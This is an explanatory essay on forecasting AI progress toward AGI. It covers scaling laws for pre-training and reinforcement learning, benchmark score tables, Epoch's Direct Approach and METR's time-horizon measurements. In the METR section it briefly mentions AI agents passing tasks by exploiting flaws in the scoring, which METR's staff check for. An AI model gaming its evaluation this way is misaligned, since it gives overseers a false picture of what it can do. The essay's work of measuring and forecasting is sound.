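# Forecasting AI Progress: Extending Current Gains or Waiting for the Hardest Problems

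## Two ways to forecast from the same evidence

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Most of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a competent human. Some people think AGI is already here, and others don't expect it until the next century or later. These forecasts differ partly because people define AGI differently and partly because they make different guesses about the technology. A good deal of the difference also comes from disagreement about which facts about today's systems to use when estimating how far off AGI is.

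Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that the best forecast extrapolates from the current scaling of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Scaling means making the models bigger and using more data and computing power, which has so far made them more capable. He expects this forecast to work if language models scale all the way to AGI. He thinks it may work even if they don't, because a replacement could arrive soon enough to cause little delay. He thinks the replacement would most likely start where language models had stopped and improve at the same rate.

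Yarrow Bouchard takes the opposite view in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard argues that bigger versions of existing models will not amount to AGI because several basic research problems remain unsolved, including reliability and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment, as a person learns on the job). On this view, how soon AGI arrives depends on how long these problems take to solve. Bouchard would track research progress on each problem rather than scores on text-based tests, while accepting that this progress is hard to quantify.

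So Alexander needs a curve to extend, while Bouchard needs to list what is missing and judge each item.

### What the words mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a passage. George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) that the model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world to do this well. Developers call this first stage pre-training. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model's successful attempts at tasks so that it makes more like them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a typical case. The company disclosed little about how it built the model, but according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, it drew on public web data, licensed data and material from users and human trainers, then used RL to get the model to reason before it responds.

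Once training ends, a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) stay fixed. The model can adapt temporarily to new material in a user's input, but it doesn't retain what it picks up. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott compare this to amnesia that resets the model with every session.

A paradigm is a basic design and training approach, and the LLM is the current one. People who say that AGI "needs a new paradigm" can mean very different amounts of work. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances from smallest to largest: business-as-usual engineering, "standard breakthroughs" about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pre-trained transformer, the 2017 network design on which LLMs run. Alexander similarly asks his opponents whether they want a replacement for the transformer or for deep learning as a whole.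 Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind counts continual learning, modeling the surrounding world and forming fundamentally new concepts among the weak points of current systems. Researchers disagree on whether better versions of existing designs can fix these, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian account of his essay.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI, or another stated level of AI, arrives. People often reduce a timeline to its median year, which loses most of the information. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead. The experts in its survey thought it 20% likely that automating all tasks or occupations would become feasible by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. The median alone would leave out the 20% chance that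 this becomes feasible decades earlier.

AGI is the hardest term, because two people could agree month by month about every future model and still give dates years apart if they define AGI differently. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that some people define it by performance on benchmarks, others by a system's internal workings or its economic impact. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared AGI achieved in 2023, because the language models of the time could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term before companies took it up, still does not apply it to current systems, since he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole internet first. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that current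 systems are "emerging AGI" but not yet "competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's graded scale. In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

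### One record, two inductions

A single table of scores can support opposite forecasts. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with at least the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, made each worth ten points, and tested two OpenAI models on tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give people.

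| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

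The total in the bottom row rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, or 12 points a year. At that rate, it would gain the remaining 43 points in another three and a half years and reach a full score in early 2029. The score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. In this framework, long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new information, which is roughly what other writers call continual learning. A straight line through its two scores never reaches ten, and even a forecaster who suspects some progress too small for the test to detect would expect a long wait.

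Both forecasts assume the future will resemble the past, but they cannot both be right. The total includes the storage row, so it cannot rise above 90 without progress on storage. Anyone who extrapolates the total to 100 therefore assumes, usually without noticing, that storage will start to improve before the other nine abilities reach their maximum scores.

How the scores are combined also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so a gain in mathematics makes up for a gap elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also computes a geometric mean from the same results, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. GPT-5's working memory has four parts, with normalised scores of 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for vision and 50 for combining the senses. The ordinary average is 43.8, while the geometric mean is given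 as 1.9. Strictly, the geometric mean would be zero, so the calculation must replace the 0 with a tiny positive number.

The zero for storage comes from a test that disables external tools for long-term memory, so whatever a model could manage with, say, a file of notes does not count. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to this choice. Khoja and Hiscott defend the restriction. They grant that a model can imitate long-term memory by holding a great deal of text in its input, but say this is not practical over weeks or months. The record is also getting old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the framework still showed scores for only these two models.

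Even people who worked on the table draw different lessons about AI progress. Khoja, one of its co-authors, gives a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. A model cannot pass 95 without more than half of the storage points, and he thinks that progress on storage needs one standard breakthrough and probably no paradigm shift. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, is also a co-author. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, he complains that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. His criticism of claims that AGI is already here doesn't rule out its coming soon, but it shows that he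 puts little weight on a rising total score.

Bouchard describes two ways to extrapolate from past AI progress and rejects both. Someone with a vague sense that AI has made a lot of progress can predict a lot more, and use their imagination to fill in the details. If they look instead at specific problems and find little recent progress on them, they can conclude that solving them will take centuries. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Bouchard holds that extrapolating a trend without a theory of what causes it is no better than believing in magic.

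This is a reasonable demand, but Bouchard may not meet it. The post concludes that AGI is very unlikely within the next five to ten years, based on a "vague intuition" about how research on the basic problems has gone. This looks a lot like a milder form of the pessimistic induction, with "not soon" in place of "centuries".

Slow progress can also speed up abruptly. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The AGI Society reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Bouchard could fairly reply that a benchmark score is not a solved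 research problem. Still, a forecast that extended the spring scores would have been badly wrong within months.

### Three questions that people run together

Part of the disagreement persists because people are arguing about several questions at once. One is whether scores will keep rising as developers spend more, and how fast. On this question, people who expected rapid progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that nearly everyone, including himself, had expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic. This doesn't guarantee similar progress over the next 18 months. Genewein's essay, as described in *Что будет после AGI*, lists a shortage of good data, diminishing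 returns from larger models and the limits of physical infrastructure as reasons why scaling might slow.

A trend can continue without leading to AGI if it measures the wrong thing. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asks which trend we are supposed to extrapolate. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, uses the full automation of remote work as his milestone, and he says no benchmark captures it. People want to extrapolate their sense of how impressive the systems are, but it is very unclear how impressive a system must become before it can do most remote jobs. Bouchard's argument is also relevant, since one could accept every benchmark gain of the coming decade and still hold that continual learning will remain unsolved. Alexander's position is unusual because he can concede the point about LLMs and keep his forecast, as long as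 the next paradigm arrives quickly.

Whether to act before knowing depends on probabilities and stakes much more than on the most likely date. Alexander wrote his essay against people who go straight from "AGI needs a new paradigm" to "AGI is not worth worrying about". He puts the chance of another advance as big as the LLM at 25% within three years, and if that is anywhere near right, their conclusion doesn't follow. The same reasoning applies to lower estimates. Bouchard's "very unlikely" within five to ten years still leaves some probability, and how much that should count depends on the consequences. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), applies this to planning. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but not the baseline, so he considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback if events take longer.

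A person can consistently expect the trend to continue, doubt that it leads to AGI, and want governments to prepare anyway.

### The method does not fix the date

How people forecast AGI is not always a guide to when they expect it. Alexander and Bouchard fit the pattern in which people who extrapolate expect AGI soon and people who focus on unsolved problems expect it late, but many others do not.

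In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that his subfield of AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. In a very pure example of trend extrapolation, he assumed that rate would continue and estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same method to a 2016 expert survey and got 36 years from all the responses together, 32 years from answers about machine learning as a whole, and 142 years from people with at least twenty years in their subfield.

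The choice of curve affects a forecast as much as the choice of whom to ask. Erdil extrapolates Nvidia's revenue to the level he associates with full automation of remote work. Revenue would reach that level in seven to eight years if it grew by a constant percentage, but would take centuries if it grew by a constant dollar amount.

Erdil also distrusts extrapolation as a general method, but this leads him to expect more progress. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) accepts that past rates are a decent guide for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. For tasks it cannot do at all, he would start from the human brain, which proves that a machine with a certain amount of computation and data can do them. He argues that forecasters who rely on present capabilities will dramatically underestimate future progress. His example is a 2016 list of what AI could and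 could not do, which mentioned none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming and image generation. Yet in April 2025 his own median forecast for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, which was sooner than the economists who extrapolate expected but, by his own description, relatively bearish within the AI field.

A list of unsolved problems can also support different forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that researchers still have to solve continual learning, memory and reasoning before AGI is possible, a list that overlaps with Bouchard's. He now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*; in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public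 take the technology more seriously, so his statements call for some caution. His position is still coherent, and he differs from Bouchard in thinking that the missing pieces will come quickly.

Long study does not seem to remove such differences. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question when they compared forecasts in *AI Timelines*, an earlier exchange. They all forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years.

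## Predicting large training runs from small ones

A company planning an expensive training run wants to know how good the model will be before paying for it. Its researchers can train a series of much smaller models, measure how the error falls as the models grow, and extend the curve. This is the best-tested form of trend extrapolation in AI. It forecasts a model's error at predicting text very well, but it is much less reliable for the abilities that matter in forecasting AGI.

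### The formula and how researchers fit it

The error that matters in pre-training is the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave, on average, to the words that actually came next. A model that gave each of them a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a simple scaling law for it:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is compute, the amount of calculation used in training, and c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because most sentences could continue in more than one way. The first term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows because its exponent b is negative. Researchers train several small models, plot loss against compute, and find the values of a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the points.

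Suppose a small run ends with a loss of 2.7, of which 1.7 is irreducible, and the reducible part scales with compute to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen only for illustration. A thousand times more compute multiplies the reducible part by 1000^(−0.05), or about 0.71, so the loss falls to 2.41. A second thousandfold increase brings it to 2.20, so halving the reducible part takes about a million times the original compute.

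The cost depends heavily on the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), who trained the model Chinchilla, used a law that separates a model's size N from the amount of training text D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. Under the best split, the loss terms for N and D, which have exponents α and β, shrink at the same rate as compute grows. The reducible loss then falls with compute at an exponent of αβ/(α+β), as Lourie, Cho and colleagues note in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). DeepMind's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, as reported in Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, give an exponent of about 0.15. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about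 65%, and halving it takes 90 times the compute instead of a million times.

Fitting such a law requires tuning the small models carefully, because otherwise the curve is fitted to noise. Lourie and colleagues fitted theirs to models with 4 to 34 million parameters (weights) and tested it on one with 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer picks before training starts. With 4 combinations per size they could see no law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one. The law was clear with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

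Even with good tuning, the curve can be unreliable far beyond the data. When the same researchers fitted the law several times to independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Small models' losses are so far above the irreducible loss that they provide little information about its value.

Mistakes in these fits have affected how developers train large models. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose paper made scaling laws famous, concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data. Two years later, Hoffmann's group found that the two should grow at the same rate and that developers had been training their large models on too little text.

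OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of the method in March 2023. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, its researchers used models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute to predict the final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. By OpenAI's account, the prediction was highly accurate. They also used models with 1,000 times less compute to forecast the pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). The average improved smoothly, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. OpenAI claimed to predict only "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and it chose which forecasts to publish.

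### Why a smooth error curve can hide a sudden ability

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time (0.90 to the 50th power). At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who tested the first model on a hundred such tasks would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might reasonably conclude that the model lacked the ability.

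*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives the same effect from the scaling law. The chance of producing a correct answer is the product of the chances of producing each word in it. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding up the losses, and the success rate comes out as

exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is again the size of the model and c is a constant for the task. This curve stays near zero for a long time, climbs steeply and then levels off. Its logarithm is an ordinary power law, so in principle a forecaster could see the climb coming by measuring very low success rates precisely enough.

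The derivation assumes that every word of the answer gets easier at the same rate and that none has any irreducible loss. Real tasks can be easier than this, since a model may notice a mistake and go back, but they can also be harder. If a model does 49 of the 50 steps with 99.9% reliability and the last with 1%, it finishes the task about 1% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is 98%, and a forecaster using that average would expect it to succeed about a third of the time. This is Bouchard's argument about unsolved problems on a small scale, because one step that doesn't improve limits the success rate of the whole task.

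Researchers have argued since 2022 about how common such surprises are. Wei and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which models below a certain size scored close to chance, with no visible trend, while larger ones did clearly better. They called these abilities emergent. If they were right, small runs can give no warning of some of what large models will do. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) answered that the jumps could come from how researchers scored the tasks. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer makes gradual improvement look sudden, and a finer measure would show it as gradual.

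Later work has partly supported each side. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that changing the metric removes some of the jumps but not others. Du and colleagues (2024), whose work Krajewski and colleagues also discuss, link some of the jumps to a loss threshold, with the ability appearing only once the loss falls below it.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer's group went on to examine why scores remain hard to forecast. Their explanation, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises it, concerns tests that count only the option a model rates highest. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% passes if it gives the most likely wrong answer 30%, but fails if it gives that answer 45%. Forecasting the score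 therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers, and the overall loss contains little information about those.

Schaeffer's argument is a good reason to doubt that large models acquire abilities suddenly. It is less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster needs to know beforehand which fine-grained measure to follow and what level of it corresponds to finishing the job. Employers also care about the finished job, so for them the jump from 0.5% to 60% is real.

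### How often benchmark scores follow a law

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, checking whether the score on each task followed a straight line after they transformed the loss in a standard way. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

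The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in one group's experiments and a clean one in another's, although both groups trained their models on the same text. In another comparison, changing only the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple are more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. In their formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute, the same shape as the product of steps above. They predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than the runs used for the fit, and were off by two percentage points on average. The largest average error was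 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie's group counted a sudden rise as irregular because it is hard to predict from smaller models, while the formula from Krajewski's group at Apple allows for an S-shaped rise. Krajewski's group also fixed the mix of training data and, for this test, the ratio of text to model size, whereas Lourie's compared results from several groups. Krajewski's group left out every run that scored less than five points above chance because such scores were too noisy. Their method is therefore useful for abilities that small models already show to some degree, but it gives no forecast for abilities that small models don't show at all, which are the ones at issue when people disagree about AGI.

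This is less of a problem for developers than for forecasters. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. A company that wants a better model can therefore aim for a lower loss without knowing which abilities will come with it. The link between loss and abilities no longer holds once the data change or the model goes through post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change benchmark scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute.

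### Whether reinforcement learning follows a law

That matters more now that developers put so much effort into RL. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people are applying their confidence in pre-training to RL without having earned it. He writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that pre-training loss improved almost as predictably as a physical law, over many orders of magnitude of compute. For RL on tasks with checkable answers, he says, "we have no well fit publicly known trend". He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that total RL compute would have to rise about a millionfold to give a boost similar to one GPT generation.

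Patel put the objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an interview published in 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that RL was behaving just as pre-training had. Other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training time, and he said Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of RL tasks. He expected broader training to bring broader abilities, as he had seen happen between GPT-1 and GPT-2. He gave no curves or figures for the RL results, so his answer doesn't supply the public evidence Patel was asking about.

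Log-linear gains are also less impressive than they may sound, because each tenfold increase in compute adds only the same number of points. If each increase adds ten points, going from 40% to 90% takes 100,000 times the compute. And the line has to flatten eventually, because scores can't exceed 100%.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, built the bend into their formula:

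R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. If B is 2, the model makes 80% of the gain by twice that compute and 94% by four times.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. So Patel was wrong if he meant that nobody had published a fitted law, because this one came out two months before his essay. But his broader complaint still holds, because Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run from its first half, whereas OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss across a gap thousands of times larger.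 They also measured success on problems held out from the same collection that the model trained on.

The ceiling in this law depends on the training method. Changing the numerical precision of the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Forecasters should therefore not treat a fitted ceiling as the limit of RL in general, since someone may soon find a better method. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better in short runs end up worse in long ones.

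It's also hard to tell from a short run whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a log-linear law and Khatri's S-shaped one to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both laws fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, close to double the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions held up well on mathematics but were less reliable on coding and planning. One would therefore expect to see Amodei's log-linear gains whether or not RL is about to level off.

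If RL only makes a model more likely to use methods it already has, the gains should run out once the model reliably uses the best of them. Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern in mathematics, where RL raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle task that the original model almost never solved, RL raised one model's first-attempt share from 3.8% to 9.9% and its share solved at least once from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that reweighting existing methods could produce either result, so solving more problems at least once doesn't prove that the model learned anything new.

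Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL) together by training small models on chess. A model's loss after pre-training was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of RL, and models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during RL. On hard puzzles, RL led the models to make correct moves that they had almost never made before. Longer pre-training was also linked to better RL results in a language model trained on mathematical text. If this holds for the largest models, an RL curve from one generation will underestimate the performance of the next, because the next generation will start RL from a better pre-trained model.

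The reach of the published predictions differs a great deal.

| Source | Predicted quantity | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Loss on the company's own code | Up to 10,000 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times |
| Khatri and colleagues | Held-out mathematics problems, during RL | 2 times |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mathematics, coding and planning, during RL | Nearly 2 times |

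RL results can be predicted over larger increases in compute when the setting is simpler. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over a hundredfold increase in compute for programs learning to play two video games. For RL that trains language models to act as agents, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a scaling law to models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but warns that nobody has verified it at 70 billion or above.

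### From a loss to a date

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, tries to use the pre-training law to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which is not quite the same as AGI. Epoch assumes that automating science would be enough to make AI transformative, and that a model can do science as well as a human scientist if nobody can tell its papers from a scientist's. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, worked through the method step by step.

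Suppose an ideal judge reads a text one word at a time to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. The average evidence from each word is roughly the model's reducible loss, L − E, which measures how far the model is from the best possible prediction of human text. To go from undecided to 90% sure, the judge needs odds of nine to one, which is 2.2 on the logarithmic scale used for loss. The judge therefore needs about 2.2/(L − E) words.

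Human judges are slower, so Epoch multiplies this number by a slowdown factor, φ. It sets a threshold, ψ, for how much text the model must produce without being detected, roughly the length of one scientific paper. With a threshold of 10,000 words and a slowdown of 50, for example, the reducible loss must fall to about 0.011. The scaling law converts that loss into an amount of compute. Epoch rules out amounts that developers have already used without producing transformative AI, then estimates when someone could afford the remaining amounts, given trends in algorithms, chips and spending. The version that Convergence Analysis examined gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

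The scaling law has the most data behind it, but the forecast depends more on assumptions about the human judge. Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters in the calculation, and small changes in it greatly change the compute required. If the ratio rises tenfold, the reducible loss has to be ten times lower, which takes about three million times more compute with DeepMind's exponent of 0.15. When Convergence Analysis asked for ten papers' worth of convincing text instead of one, the median moved from 2033 to 2057. When they assumed that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones, it moved to 2076. Epoch's own range for the slowdown, 6.6 to 433, was a guess, but Epoch has described an experiment that could measure the slowdown.

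Corrections to the scaling law matter too, though less. Epoch later tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit and got different constants. In a separate version of the forecast, whose dates don't match the ones above, the new constants brought the median forward from 2054 to 2044.

Better measurements would still leave the assumption that a model is as good as a scientist if experts can't tell its papers from a scientist's. The assumption is somewhat plausible, because a model would need sensible methods and consistent results to fool an expert for a whole paper, and it's hard to see how it could do this every time without understanding the science. But a paper only reports work, and a model could write a flawless account of an experiment without being able to choose a worthwhile one, run it or notice that it had failed.

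The assumption can also make the compute estimate too high. An AI system might do excellent science without writing like a human, which is one reason Epoch calls its estimate an upper bound. RL makes this more likely because it rewards a model for correct answers rather than for sounding like a person. A forecast based only on pre-training loss leaves out whatever RL adds.

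## Predicting long tasks from short ones

Time horizons avoid that gap because researchers measure them on finished models, after RL and all other training. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the measure in March 2025. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued and also held for real software work, they expected that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

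Critics mostly accept the measurements, but they doubt that models will soon reliably complete tasks they now complete half the time. They also doubt that tasks a computer can grade are much like the work people are paid to do.

### How METR gets from a stopwatch to a trend

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. AI agents (models with software that lets them use tools) then attempt each task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that length is a useful scale because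 agents often seem to have the knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR then plots the logarithm of H against release date for the models that led the field when they came out. A straight line on this plot means a constant doubling time for H.

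A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since the people METR times don't know the project beforehand. Someone who did know it might need much less time.

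| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 16 hours or more |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. These values are imprecise, with a range for Opus 4.5 of just under three hours to just over twelve. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

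The doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. In the January 2026 data, it was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks. On the older, smaller set, the doubling time measured from 2024 was 109 days.

The rate is nevertheless more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about three and a half months of progress at an 89-day doubling time. The rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have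 underestimated how long those tasks are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

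The fast growth since 2024 doesn't seem to have come only from models crossing the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it, and the horizon still rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between that model and Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months. This is only a rough check because both values have wide ranges.

### Extending the line to a month of work

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, uses 167 hours as a working month in its projection. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. The 80% horizon was only about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the METR chart reproduced in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), so reaching 167 hours at that reliability takes 5.4 doublings.

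| Doubling time | Months until a 167-hour horizon at 50% success | Months until a 167-hour horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | 16 |
| 4 months | 14 | 22 |
| 196 days | 22 | 35 |

Counting from spring 2026, these dates run from early 2027 to early 2029, all within the five-year period of Kwa and colleagues' original forecast.

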